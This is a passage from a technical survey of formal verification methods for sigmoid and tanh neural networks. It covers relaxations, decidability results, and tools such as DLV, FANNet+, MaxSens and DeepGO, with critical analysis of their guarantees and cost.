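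Interval bounds are loose on the cell from 0.2 to 0.4, where the first neuron ranges from 0.0009 to almost 1 and the second from almost 0 to 0.9991. The verifier subtracts the lowest value of the second from the highest value of the first, which proves only that b is below about 1. No single x gives both of these values, but the calculation doesn't account for the neurons sharing an input. Proving b ≤ 0.95 with equal cells and interval bounds takes 76 cells.

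Relaxations with straight lines keep some of the connection. For each neuron, the verifier finds one line that lies above the curve and one that lies below it over the neuron's range of inputs. The lines are functions of x, so the verifier can add and subtract them before looking for the largest value. Between 0.27 and 0.33, the first neuron's input runs from 0 to 6, where the sigmoid is concave, and a tangent lies above the curve. The second neuron's input runs from −6 to 0, where the sigmoid is convex, and a tangent lies below. Taking both tangents at x = 0.3 gives

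first neuron ≤ 0.953 + 4.52(x − 0.3)

second neuron ≥ 0.047 + 4.52(x − 0.3)

When the verifier subtracts the second line from the first, the terms containing x cancel, and b is at most about 0.905 on the whole cell, which is its exact maximum. Interval bounds show that b is below 0.5 on the two remaining cells, from 0 to 0.27 and from 0.33 to 1, because the first neuron is at most 0.5 on the left cell and the second is at least 0.5 on the right cell. The verifier therefore proves the property with three cells.

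| How the verifier bounds b | Cells needed to prove b ≤ 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant 25, equal cells | 279 |
| Interval bounds, equal cells | 76 |
| Lipschitz constant 25, halving only undecided cells | 26 |
| Tangent lines in the middle cell, interval bounds outside it | 3 |

This comparison favours the tangent lines. The cuts at 0.27 and 0.33 were chosen knowing where each neuron passes its centre, and the slopes cancel exactly because the two neurons have equal weights. In a larger network, a neuron's input range often includes both sides of zero. The sigmoid is neither convex nor concave over such a range, so a line that stays above the curve must leave a wider gap.

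The verifier also has to choose which lines to use. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, derive a formula for a tangent line's height given its slope, so one number per neuron determines the line. They then adjust all the slopes together to make the final bound as tight as possible. The slopes must stay within limits that depend on each neuron's input range. Any slopes within these limits give a valid bound, so stopping the adjustment early makes the bound looser but still sound.

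Chevalier and colleagues cite earlier work on a "convex relaxation barrier", which found that even tight relaxations of individual neurons are sometimes too loose to decide a property. Such a relaxation encloses each neuron separately, so it allows combinations of neuron values that no input produces. Antal and colleagues note that enclosing several neurons jointly is tighter but often adds exponentially many constraints. When the bound is too loose, the verifier has to split cells, though usually far fewer than a uniform grid would need.

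### Why gradient search cannot prove that there is no violation

Gradient search starts at some input and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the violation function v rises fastest. It is a natural way to look for counterexamples because it uses the network's weights and does not have to fill the region with points. If it reaches an input where v is positive, that input disproves the property, and running the network on it once confirms this.

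When a search finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or it may have stopped in the wrong place. The bump function shows one reason a search can stop. At x = 0.2 the function's slope is about 0.09, enough to guide a search towards the bump. At x = 0.5 the slope is about −0.000004. At x = 0.6, a program that uses single precision rounds both sigmoids to exactly 1 and both slopes to exactly 0, so the search has no direction to follow. Searches that take steps of a fixed length work better where the slope is small, but not where it is zero.

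Local peaks are the other difficulty. Add a second bump, 0.3 times as high, centred at 0.7:

b(x) + 0.3·b(x − 0.4)

Its second peak is about 0.27, well below the permitted 0.5. A search with small steps and accurate arithmetic climbs to this peak and stops there if it starts anywhere to the right of about 0.506. The search therefore misses the violation at 0.3 from nearly half of all starting points.

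Repeating the search from random starting points helps a great deal when the network has one input. If a fraction p of the region leads to a violation, the chance that n independent starts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about one in a million for p = 0.5 and n = 20. With many inputs, p can be tiny. If a search had to start in the correct half of each input's range to succeed, p would be 2⁻²⁰ for 20 inputs, and 20 starts would almost certainly fail. Because p is unknown and could be tiny without being zero, no number of failed searches justifies a "safe" verdict.

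More generally, each search ends at an actual input, and the value of v there is only a lower bound on the maximum of v. A proof of safety needs an upper bound. Gradient search can supply one if v is concave, because the tangent plane to a concave function at any point lies on or above the function everywhere. One value and one gradient then bound v from above over the whole box, and every local maximum is a global one. For example, b is concave between 0.27 and 0.33, so a search that reaches 0.3 has found the maximum on that interval and proved it. Corner checks are therefore conclusive when the violation function is convex, and gradient search is conclusive when it is concave, but a sigmoid network's violation function is generally neither.

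When Chevalier and colleagues adjust slopes, they also use gradient search, but theirs yields proofs because it searches over valid bounds instead of inputs. Even if the search gets stuck, the bound it has reached holds at every point in the region. Verifiers can combine the two methods, searching over inputs to find counterexamples and over bounds to prove that none exist. If neither search succeeds on a cell, the verifier can split it.

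### Whether an algorithm can always decide

Can splitting go on forever? It can if the worst margin is exactly zero. Consider the two-neuron network

f(x) = σ(x) + σ(−x)

The network f(x) = σ(x) + σ(−x), where σ is the sigmoid, outputs 1 for every x, so the property f(x) ≤ 1 holds. On a cell from −r to r, interval bounds allow each neuron to reach σ(r), so the upper bound on f is 2σ(r), which is more than 1 for every positive r. Linear bounds also fail, because a line above a curved function and a line below it cannot coincide on any cell. The verifier will therefore return "unknown" however often it halves the cells.

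For properties that keep an output on one side of a threshold throughout a closed box, refinement with sound bounds settles every case except an exact tie, where the worst margin is zero, provided that the program computes the sigmoid to as many digits as it needs. If the worst margin μ is positive, cells of half-width below μ/L are small enough for a proof. If the property fails, v is positive somewhere and, by continuity, throughout a small neighbourhood, which a sufficiently fine grid will hit. Whether an algorithm exists that settles every case, including ties, is the question of decidability.

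Verification is decidable for ReLU networks. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* proves this by turning the network into a formula of linear real arithmetic. Each neuron becomes the condition "the input is at most 0 and the output is 0, or the input is positive and the output equals the input". A finite automaton can then read the binary digits of all the variables in parallel and check the formula's additions digit by digit, carrying as in ordinary arithmetic. The formula has a solution exactly when some sequence of digits passes the check, and an algorithm can determine whether such a sequence exists. The proof also covers more ambitious properties, such as whether two networks always choose the same class.

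The sigmoid contains an exponential, which linear arithmetic cannot express. In some cases algebra removes it. With z = e^(−x), the tie above becomes

1/(1 + z) + z/(1 + z) = 1

which is true for every positive z. Ivanov and colleagues use this substitution to prove that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer and inputs in given intervals. They rescale the inputs so that all the weights become integers, and replace each e^(−xⱼ) by a new variable. Each neuron is then a fraction built from powers of these variables, and the property becomes a statement about polynomials. Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every such statement.

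Their theorem requires e to the power of each bias and each rescaled input limit to be a rational number. This rules out nearly every real network, because the biases and limits in a computer are rational, and e to any rational power except 0 is irrational. Ivanov and colleagues consider the condition mild because very slight changes to the parameters can satisfy it. But a slight change can break a tie, and ties are the only cases in which the theorem offers more than refinement does.

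A standard argument removes the condition. If all weights, biases and limits are rational, then every troublesome constant is an integer power of t = e^(1/D), where D is a common denominator. The property becomes a statement about polynomials that involve t, and Tarski's method reduces it to finding the signs of finitely many polynomials in t with integer coefficients. Since e is transcendental (not a root of any nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients), so is t. A polynomial on the list is therefore zero at t only if all its coefficients are zero, and computing t to enough digits settles the sign of the others. The property is thus also decidable for one-hidden-layer networks with rational parameters.

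The substitution fails with two hidden layers. The second layer applies the exponential to a fraction that already contains exponentials, and no choice of new variables removes both the inner and outer exponentials. For such networks, Ivanov and colleagues rely on a 1996 theorem by Macintyre and Wilkie, which states that the answer to Tarski's question about the exponential function is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The result covers sigmoid networks with any number of layers and rational parameters, and Ivanov and colleagues note that similar results hold for tanh.

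Schanuel's conjecture states that if none of the n numbers z₁, …, zₙ is a sum of rational multiples of the others, then at least n of the 2n numbers z₁, …, zₙ, e^(z₁), …, e^(zₙ) are algebraically independent, meaning that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects them. It would imply, for example, that e + π is irrational, which nobody has proved. The conjecture matters for verification because calculating two expressions to more and more digits eventually reveals any difference between them but can never confirm that they are equal. If the conjecture is true, exponential expressions are equal only for algebraic reasons, which an algorithm can look for.

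Macintyre and Wilkie's theorem still depends on Schanuel's conjecture. *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* (2025) lists neural network verification among the problems for which researchers have used the theorem to obtain conditional results. *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (2026), which studies networks that process graphs, explicitly marks the theorems that need the conjecture.

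The link in the other direction, from verification back to Tarski's problem, is the one that Isac and colleagues proved only with the extra activation ln(max(0, x) + 1). Their proof shows why they need it. For x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(x + 1) = ln(x)

where σ⁻¹ and tanh⁻¹ are the inverse functions. The third term comes from the extra activation. Once a network can express logarithms, it can express multiplication as well, because ln(ab) = ln(a) + ln(b), and together these are enough to encode any instance of Tarski's exponential function problem. Without the extra activation, verification might be decidable even if Tarski's problem is not.

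Reachability for feed-forward sigmoid and tanh networks with rational parameters is proved decidable for one hidden layer. For more layers it is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true, and the general question is open. Antal and colleagues are therefore wrong to say in their introduction that reachability for activations like sigmoid and tanh is "in most cases undecidable", though their own results are unaffected because they concern only piecewise linear functions. No proof of undecidability exists for these feed-forward networks. Such a proof would give a negative answer to Tarski's problem and, by Macintyre and Wilkie's theorem, show that Schanuel's conjecture is false.

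Two related results may contribute to the confusion. Isac and colleagues mention that real arithmetic becomes undecidable if it includes the sine function along with the exponential and the constants π and log 2. Because sine repeats forever, the solutions of sin(πx) = 0 are exactly the whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide all statements about whole-number arithmetic. This argument does not apply to sigmoid and tanh, because they do not repeat.

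The other result concerns networks that run in a loop. *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a ReLU network with four neurons per layer, applied repeatedly to its own output, ever reaches a given region. Such a network can simulate any computer program by storing the program's memory in the digits of its state, so an algorithm that could always answer this question could also determine whether any program ever stops, which is impossible. This matters for controllers that must stay safe for unlimited time. With a fixed limit on the number of steps, the question is decidable for ReLU networks.

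In practice, verifiers avoid the open question by accepting a tolerance. In the "robust" variant that *Iterated Narrow Networks* defines, the verifier must report a problem if some output comes within a distance δ of the forbidden set, and must report none if every output stays more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in between. A "safe" answer is still sound, because it rules out every output within δ of the forbidden set, but a reported problem may be an output that comes close to the set without entering it. Solving this variant does not rely on a conjecture. Ivanov and colleagues likewise obtain a decidable problem by relaxing every constraint by a small amount.

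For anyone choosing a verifier, the open question matters much less than the size of the margin. An exact tie is unlikely in a trained network, but a small margin is common and is enough to make the number of cells unmanageable. A proof of Schanuel's conjecture would not reduce that number.

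## Exhaustive search over finitely many inputs

Huang and colleagues' tool, DLV, searches finitely many points for changes of class, and they tried it on image classifiers with up to 138 million weights. They prove that such a search can amount to full verification under an assumption that nobody can check at that size. Without that assumption, DLV can find counterexamples but can't show that there are none.

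### How DLV searches a layer

The user supplies an image and a region around it in which a human should see no change of class. DLV can begin in the input layer or in a hidden layer, where the region is a box around the values that the image produces. The basic step is a manipulation, which raises or lowers the values of some of the chosen neurons by a fixed amount. The points before and after the step are opposite corners of a small box. A set of manipulations is valid at a point if these boxes surround the point, so the search can move in every direction.

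A ladder is a chain of manipulations that starts at the image's own values and continues until the next step would leave the region. Several steps are possible at each point, so the ladders form a tree. The tree must be complete, meaning it follows every valid step from every point, and covering, meaning the small boxes together fill the region. If the class is the same at every point of the tree, the region has zero variation, and DLV reports the image as safe for that layer. With two neurons that can each move one step either way, the tree has nine points, the starting point and the eight around it.

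DLV then repeats the search in the next layer, subject to two conditions. The new region, when traced back, must cover the old one. Each step in the old layer must also be reproduced by some sequence of steps in the new one, a condition Huang and colleagues call refinement. The search ends when it finds a change of class or reaches the output layer.

DLV uses the SMT solver Z3 for tasks it cannot do just by running the network. Z3 looks for step sizes that satisfy refinement, a condition of the form "for every step in the old layer there is a sequence of steps in the new one". Z3 also traces hidden values back to an image, but only where the layers are piecewise linear. For sigmoid layers, DLV applies the inverse function directly.

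DLV discards any combination of hidden values that no image produces. Such combinations are very common in the digit-recognition network, which was trained on the MNIST image collection. Its first layer has far more neurons than the image has pixels, so real images reach only a thin surface within the space of hidden values.

### What the three theorems guarantee

Huang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of safety in a layer. General safety means that every point in the region gets the same class. Safety with respect to manipulations means only that every point on the ladders does. Their theorems connect the two:

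- Theorem 1: general safety implies safety on the ladders, whatever the manipulations. This is immediate, since the ladders lie inside the region.
- Theorem 2: safety on the ladders implies general safety if the manipulations are minimal.
- Theorem 3: if the steps in one layer refine those in the layer before, safety on the ladders of the later layer implies safety on the ladders of the earlier one.

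A full proof for the input region therefore needs minimal manipulations in at least one layer. Theorem 2 then gives general safety in that layer, which implies safety for the input region by the condition on regions.

Minimal steps, as defined earlier, cannot hide a change of class between their two ends. In the narrow bump example, the step from 0.2 to 0.4 would not be minimal.

Knowing that a step is minimal requires knowing that nothing goes wrong inside its small box, which is itself a verification problem. Theorem 2 thus divides one large problem into many small ones and assumes their answers.

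Huang and colleagues acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations "is not practical" and that checking whether a given set is minimal is generally intractable. They instead refine the steps layer by layer, with the unit step as a lower limit where the values are discrete. This limit applies to 8-bit pixels but not to hidden values, which have no natural unit. By Theorem 3, each layer's search is at least as thorough as the previous layer's, but it can still step over a violation.

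In the smallest DLV experiment, a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons decides whether a point lies above or below a curve. DLV took the point (3.59, 1.11), let each coordinate move by 1 in either direction, and found the same class at all nine grid points. The region nevertheless contains points of the other class, so the "safe" result for the input layer was false. DLV then varied two neurons in the first hidden layer and found the change of class. If that search had also found nothing, the user could not have told whether the region was safe or the steps were still too long.

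The experiments also loosen Theorem 3. Exact refinement tends to produce steps so small that the search becomes impractical, so Huang and colleagues define a weaker version in which the new steps need not land on the old point, as long as it lies in the box between two successive steps no further apart than a chosen precision. They state that the exact condition holds in the MNIST experiment, but they list a precision of 1.0, as large as the step itself, for all the image networks.

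### Moves from each point, and two ways of saving work

Each of k chosen neurons can go down, stay or go up. That makes 3ᵏ combinations, and leaving out the one in which nothing moves gives

3ᵏ − 1

moves from each point. For two neurons this is 8, for five it is 242, and for 150 it is about 4 × 10⁷¹. If every neuron can take m steps in each direction, the grid has (2m + 1)ᵏ points. The image experiments use m = 1, which gives 3ᵏ.

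DLV saves work by varying only the chosen neurons. It also groups them into features of five and treats the features as independent. Huang and colleagues describe this as replacing one problem of size 2^(d₁ + … + dₘ) with m problems of sizes 2^(d₁), …, 2^(dₘ), where dᵢ is the number of neurons in feature i. With three positions per neuron, a feature of five has 3⁵ = 243 grid points.

| Network | Neurons varied | Points in the full grid | Points if each feature is searched separately |
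|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 150 | 4 × 10⁷¹ | 7,290 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 500 | 4 × 10²³⁸ | 24,300 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 1,000 | 10⁴⁷⁷ | 48,600 |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 20,000 | 10⁹⁵⁴² | 972,000 |

DLV greatly reduces the computation by varying only its chosen neurons and keeping all others at their original values. But changing one pixel usually alters many neurons in the first layer at once, so most images close to the original correspond to hidden values that the search never visits. A "safe" result for 150 neurons therefore does not establish a radius around the image within which the class is sure to stay the same.

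Treating features as independent misses their combined effects. If the margin is 1 and each of two features can lower it by at most 0.6, neither can change the class alone, but together they can bring the margin to −0.2. DLV tests some combinations because it manipulates the features one after another in a fixed order. It can also try many orders, which Huang and colleagues call multi-path search. The 30 features of the MNIST experiment have about 3 × 10³² possible orders, so DLV samples them with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries many random continuations and returns to the promising ones. The search is guaranteed to converge only with infinitely many samples.

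Even with independent features, Huang and colleagues conclude that verification is exponential in the number of features and "has prohibitive complexity for larger images".

### What DLV found

All experiments ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. In the MNIST network, which has 600,810 parameters, DLV usually found a change of class after altering fewer than 100 first-layer neurons, and sometimes fewer than 30. The search took up to several minutes. With a limit of 40 neurons, DLV could reach the output layer without finding a change, and it then reported the image as safe. A full grid over 40 neurons has about 10¹⁹ points, which would take 385,000 years to check at a million points per second, so DLV cannot have searched the full grid.

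For one CIFAR-10 image, DLV found no counterexample with up to 125 neurons, but with 145 it found one that the network classified as "truck". With up to 500 neurons, it took between a few seconds and 20 minutes to find a counterexample. For the traffic-sign network, DLV took about 20 minutes to find an altered stop sign that was classified as a speed limit of 30, and seconds to find an altered speed limit of 80 that was also classified as 30.

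VGG16, the ImageNet network, has 138 million parameters and 3.2 million neurons in the layer that DLV searched. Huang and colleagues show results for two street signs. The network classified one as a "bird house" after DLV changed 6,346 neurons, and DLV reported the other as safe after varying up to 20,000 neurons, or 0.6% of the layer. The grid over those 20,000 neurons has 10⁹⁵⁴² points, too many to check exhaustively, so "safe" here means only that DLV did not find a change of class.

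Huang and colleagues report success rates only for finding counterexamples. For completed searches that found none, they give individual cases. On 500 random MNIST images, at one to two minutes each, DLV found a counterexample for 52.3% when it could vary 75 neurons, 79% with 150 and 98% with 450. So for at least 45% of the images, the search over 75 neurons found no counterexample but the search over 450 did.

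They also ran JSMA, which uses the network's derivatives to choose which pixels to change and is not meant to be exhaustive. It found counterexamples for 99% of the images, at an average Euclidean distance of 0.11 from the original, compared with 0.27 for DLV with 450 neurons. An exhaustive search of the neighbourhood would have found the closer counterexamples.

None of this is evidence about sigmoid or tanh networks. Huang and colleagues name the layers of four of their five networks in the text, all but the traffic-sign network, and all four use ReLU. The count of 3ᵏ does not depend on the activation function either. A sigmoid layer would be easier for DLV in one respect, because the sigmoid has an inverse, whereas ReLU sends every negative number to 0, so tracing values back through it requires a solver.

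### Tree search and Lipschitz constants

Two later tools from overlapping teams searched the pixels directly instead of the hidden layers. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) describes a tool that first marks the prominent parts of the picture with SIFT, an older image-processing algorithm that doesn't use the network. The search is then a two-player game in which one player picks a part of the picture, and the other picks pixels in it and decides whether to raise or lower them. A part with 20 pixels gives the second player about two million moves, since any group of pixels is allowed.

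Wicker and colleagues explore the game with Monte Carlo tree search. With one minute per image, they found counterexamples about as well as methods that use the network's weights, and on some large networks they needed less than a second. The method is much weaker as verification. Their experiments move each chosen pixel to its highest or lowest value, and checking only these values is conclusive for convex violation functions but not in general. They also say the search "is guaranteed to terminate, but this may be impractical", and provide another stopping rule, so a search that finds no counterexample may have stopped early.

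Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) extend DLV in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, where they compute the maximum safe radius, the distance from an image to its nearest counterexample. Unlike DLV's theorems, theirs justify conclusions about the inputs between grid points. They assume that the network has a Lipschitz constant, lay a grid with spacing τ over the inputs, and prove that for small enough τ the distance to the nearest counterexample on the grid equals the true radius up to a bounded error. The theory covers sigmoid layers, among others.

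The result still depends on the size of the grid. The number of grid points rises with the Lipschitz constant, as in the cell count derived earlier. Wu and colleagues write that the number is inversely proportional to the constant, but this is true of the spacing. The error in Euclidean distance also grows with the number of inputs. On a grid with spacing 0.1, an input with 784 coordinates can be 1.4 away from the nearest grid point. The misclassified traffic sign in their example is only 0.88 away from the original, so a useful answer would need a much finer grid.

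Since the complete game is intractable, Wu and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds on the radius that improve as the search runs. The upper bound comes from Monte Carlo tree search, because the radius can be no larger than the distance to any counterexample found. The lower bound, which proves safety, comes from a version of the A* algorithm. It explores the grid outwards from the original image, guided by an estimate of the remaining distance that never exceeds the true one. When it has searched up to a given distance without finding a counterexample, there is none on the grid closer than that.

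How fast the lower bound can rise depends on how many grid points must be checked. Each elementary move changes one input by τ, up or down, so an MNIST image has 1,568 neighbours. There are about 1.2 million grid points within two moves, 644 million within three and 8 × 10¹³ within five. Without help from the estimate, checking all points within five moves would take two and a half years at a million a second, and five moves change at most five of the 784 pixels. Wu and colleagues report experiments in which the two bounds converge, but they compare their method with other tools on the upper bound, which amounts to finding counterexamples.

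### Model checking with whole-number noise

Model checkers explore finite systems, so Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019), in *FANNet*, restricted the noise on a network's inputs to whole percentages, which left finitely many inputs to check. Their network distinguishes two types of leukaemia from five genes, using a single hidden layer of 20 ReLU neurons. A model checker called nuXmv searches for a combination of noise percentages, one per input, that changes the diagnosis. They began with a wide range of noise and narrowed it until nuXmv found no such combination. For every test patient whom the network classified correctly, the final range was ±11% or wider.

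The result is exact for whole percentages, but it does not cover noise of 10.5% on one gene and 3.2% on another. Even with only whole percentages, a range of ±11% gives 23 values per gene and 23⁵ combinations, about 6.4 million.

For n combinations of noise and C classes, FANNet builds a model with

1 + nC states and nC(nC + 1) transitions

as Naseer, Hasan and Shafique (2023), in *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation*, explain. Their small example has two inputs, each with noise of 0 or 1, and two classes, so n = 4 and the model has 9 states and 72 transitions. For the leukaemia network at ±11%, the formulas give 12.9 million states and about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ transitions.

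Neither formula includes the number of neurons, because the model leaves out the hidden layers and records only the noise and the resulting class. The state explosion therefore comes from the number of noisy inputs. A network a thousand times larger with the same inputs would have the same number of states, although each would take longer to compute. For a fixed number of inputs, the number of states grows as a power of the width of the noise range, although Naseer and colleagues say the growth is exponential. Doubling the range for five inputs multiplies the count by about 32.

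Their 2023 extension, FANNet+, treats the noise as an unknown in a formula instead of giving each combination its own state. This shrinks the model to 1 + C states for C classes, or three for a two-class network. The limits on the noise become part of the property that nuXmv checks, which makes the property harder to check. Even so, on the leukaemia network and a second network that predicts heart disease, FANNet+ reached the same verdicts as FANNet up to 8,000 times faster, in seconds rather than hours.

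The heart disease network has three hidden layers and 622 parameters, and Naseer and colleagues added noise to only four of its 13 inputs. Even at ±2% noise, 5 of 36 test cases had a counterexample, and 13 had one at ±10%.

Four inputs at ±10% allow 194,481 combinations of whole percentages, which a program could test in a fraction of a second at the rate assumed above. Some of the hours FANNet takes must therefore come from how it represents the problem. Naseer and colleagues themselves found that testing every combination was faster than FANNet on the leukaemia network, although testing time rose more steeply as the noise range widened.

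FANNet+ also made it possible to try the 45 aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues had studied. Each has 13,305 parameters, against 141 for the leukaemia network. Naseer and colleagues call this about 80 times as many, though the ratio is nearer 94. The extra parameters matter little for the number of cases, since the aircraft networks have five inputs and the leukaemia network has five genes. The aircraft networks are hard because their safety properties cover wide ranges of distance, angle and speed, not a few per cent around one input. FANNet could not handle these networks even in 24 hours.

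Naseer and colleagues first checked four properties on a coarse grid. Property 1 is the limit described earlier on the score of "do nothing" for a distant, slow intruder. Property 2 requires that, under the same conditions, "do nothing" not have the highest score of the five actions. The grid had steps of 10,000 in distance and 500 in speed, even though both properties limit the intruder's speed to at most 60. Each check took a few seconds and found no violation in any network, but the solver Reluplex found violations of property 2 in 40 of the 45 networks.

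They then divided the range of each input into segments, usually two to four, picked a random value from a segment for each of four inputs, and let nuXmv search the fifth over its full range. They repeated this for every combination of segments and every choice of free input. Their segments for property 1 give 352 problems, each covering a single line through a five-dimensional box. If any problem took more than two hours, they counted the whole check as a timeout.

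The table gives the number of networks with each outcome. Under properties 3 and 4, the network must not choose "do nothing" when an intruder is straight ahead, flying towards the aircraft or away from it.

| Property | Reluplex: proved / violated / timed out | FANNet+: counterexample / none found / timed out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 / 0 / 24 | 0 / 0 / 45 |
| 2 | 2 / 40 / 3 | 34 / 0 / 11 |
| 3 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 3 / 2 / 40 |
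| 4 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 4 / 31 / 10 |

FANNet+ timed out on 106 of the 180 checks. It could not prove any property, because even a completed search covers only lines, so Naseer and colleagues do not let it return a "safe" verdict. It did well at finding counterexamples to property 2, where it found 34 of the 40 violations.

The fourth counterexample to property 4 is suspect because its printed input has the value 3 for the intruder's angle, and the property applies only to angles between −0.06 and 0.06. Naseer and colleagues present it as a violation that Reluplex and a newer solver, Marabou, had both missed, and they confirmed the network's output with Marabou's own software. But unless the printed value is a mistake, the input does not violate the property.

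All the networks in the FANNet experiments use ReLU, so sigmoid and tanh neurons did not cause the explosion in the number of states. Replacing ReLU with the sigmoid would not change the number of noise combinations, but the model checker would also have to reason about exponentials.

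## Covering inputs and system states with cells in small sigmoid and tanh networks

A verifier that covers the input region with cells can avoid reasoning about the exponentials in a sigmoid network, which a model checker has to do. It can bound a neuron's output over a cell using only the fact that the activation function never decreases, which is true of sigmoid, tanh and ReLU. Xiang, Tran and Johnson built a verifier on this property in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2017) and tried it on tanh networks with five hidden neurons.

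### Bounding the output over one cell

Liu and colleagues call this method MaxSens. It runs the network at the centre of each grid cell and computes how far the output can move from that value within the cell, which gives one box of possible outputs per cell. If no box contains a forbidden output, the verifier returns "safe". If the output at some centre is itself forbidden, that centre is a counterexample. Otherwise the verdict is "uncertain".

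The worked example has two inputs between 0 and 1, five tanh neurons with random weights, and two outputs that are weighted sums of the neurons. Cells with a half-width of 0.1 give 25 cells. Take the middle one, centred on (0.5, 0.5). The first neuron computes

tanh(−0.9507x₁ − 0.7680x₂ + 1.1836)

At the centre, the sum inside the brackets is 0.324. Within the cell it can change by at most 0.1 × (0.9507 + 0.7680), or 0.172, so it lies between 0.152 and 0.496. Since tanh always increases, the neuron's output lies between tanh(0.152) = 0.151 and tanh(0.496) = 0.459. Its value at the centre is 0.313, so it can move by at most 0.162. The other four neurons work the same way:

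| Neuron | Sum at the centre | Range of the sum | tanh at the centre | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.324 | 0.152 to 0.496 | 0.313 | 0.162 |
| 2 | −0.410 | −0.510 to −0.310 | −0.388 | 0.088 |
| 3 | −0.721 | −0.796 to −0.646 | −0.618 | 0.049 |
| 4 | 0.564 | 0.504 to 0.624 | 0.511 | 0.046 |
| 5 | −0.704 | −0.857 to −0.550 | −0.607 | 0.106 |

The method then keeps only the largest of the five moves, 0.162, and assumes every neuron in the layer can move that far. The absolute weights leading to the second output add up to 4.46, so the bound on that output's movement is 4.46 × 0.162, or 0.72. Using each neuron's own figure would give a bound of 0.49. The output moves by only about 0.25, because the five neurons share two inputs and cannot all reach their worst cases at once.

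Each further layer adds a loss of this kind, which smaller cells reduce. Xiang and colleagues report 0.044 seconds for the 25 cells and 0.251 seconds for 1,600 cells with a half-width of 0.0125. Both times are short, but with five inputs the finer grid would have about 100 million cells and take four and a half hours at the same rate.

In a second test on the same network, 15 cells left the property undecided and 60 cells proved it. In the third test, a network with five tanh neurons predicts the position of the end of a two-joint robot arm from its joint angles. The property is that the predicted position stays within a given rectangle for angles from 60° to 120°, although the network was trained only on angles between 75° and 105°. With cells of half-width 0.05 radians, the verdict was "uncertain". The researchers then ran the network on 5,000 random inputs and found no violation, but rightly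 did not accept this as a proof. Reducing the half-width to 0.02 radians, which takes 729 cells, proved the property.

### Splitting only where the property is in doubt

Most of those 729 cells were smaller than necessary, because the predicted position was far from the edge of the rectangle. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*, therefore start with the whole region as one box and halve only the boxes whose range of outputs touches the forbidden set. The algorithm returns "uncertain" if a box is narrower than a chosen tolerance and still undecided. On the robot arm, the proof needed 15 boxes and took 0.27 seconds.

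They also compared the two methods on a random network with two inputs and five hidden layers of ten neurons, whose activation function they do not state. Equal cells needed 111,556 boxes and 294 seconds, while the adaptive method needed 4,095 boxes and 21 seconds.

Xiang and colleagues credit the saving to using the property to choose where to split. But the newer method also keeps a separate range for each neuron, which gives 0.49 instead of 0.72 in the cell worked through above. Tighter bounds also reduce the number of splits, and the experiments do not separate the two effects.

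Their largest test is a digit classifier with 400 inputs, one hidden layer of 25 sigmoid neurons and 10 sigmoid outputs. They let each of the nine pixels in the top left corner of an image change by up to 0.5 and proved that the class could not change. For the image they show, the proof took 512 halvings, which is 2⁹, the number of pieces that cutting each of the nine pixel ranges once would produce. They then proved the same for all 5,000 images in their set.

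This is a proof for a sigmoid network with 400 inputs, but only nine of them varied. The corner of a digit image is also usually blank, so pixels there probably affect the network's output less than pixels in the middle. Even so, widening the patch to 16 pixels was enough to make the network classify one image of a 2 as a 1.

The tests involve at most 50 hidden neurons, so they give little information about larger networks. Xiang and colleagues prove that the excess width of the output range is at most the width of the input box times the layer-by-layer Lipschitz constant described earlier. That constant can grow exponentially with depth. They concede that their 2017 method could not handle large networks.

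### Searching with a Lipschitz constant

DeepGO, a tool by Ruan and colleagues, searches directly for a network's lowest and highest outputs. It runs the network at a few inputs and uses a Lipschitz constant K to bound how low the output can fall between them. Suppose one input varies from 0 to 1, K is 1, and the output is 0.6 at 0 and 0.8 at 1. Lines falling inward from each end with slope 1 stay at or below the output until they meet, where the input is 0.4 and their height is 0.2. The minimum output is therefore between 0.2 and 0.6.

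DeepGO next runs the network at the point where the lines meet. If the output there is 0.5, the new lines on both sides reach down only to 0.35, so after three runs the minimum must lie between 0.35 and 0.5. DeepGO continues the search until these two bounds differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

This works for any layer that has a Lipschitz constant. Ruan and colleagues prove that ½‖W‖ is a valid constant for a sigmoid layer with weight matrix W, and ‖W‖ for a tanh layer, where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼, so ¼‖W‖ is also valid for a sigmoid layer. The solvers they compare DeepGO with required piecewise linear networks, so they could not handle sigmoid or tanh layers.

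With several inputs, DeepGO nests one search inside another, as explained earlier, so the number of runs can multiply with every input that varies. The tolerances of the nested searches only add up. A larger network makes each run slower, and it needs more runs only if it also makes the output change faster. Their timings on networks with two inputs fit this account:

| Layers | Neurons | DeepGO | SHERLOCK | Reluplex |
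|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.4 s | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s |
| 1 | 200 | 1.0 s | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s |
| 1 | 500 | 6.8 s | 17.8 s | timed out |
| 1 | 500 | 5.3 s | 7.6 s | timed out |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.8 s | 7 min 58 s | timed out |
| 6 | 250 | 15.1 s | 9 min 48 s | timed out |

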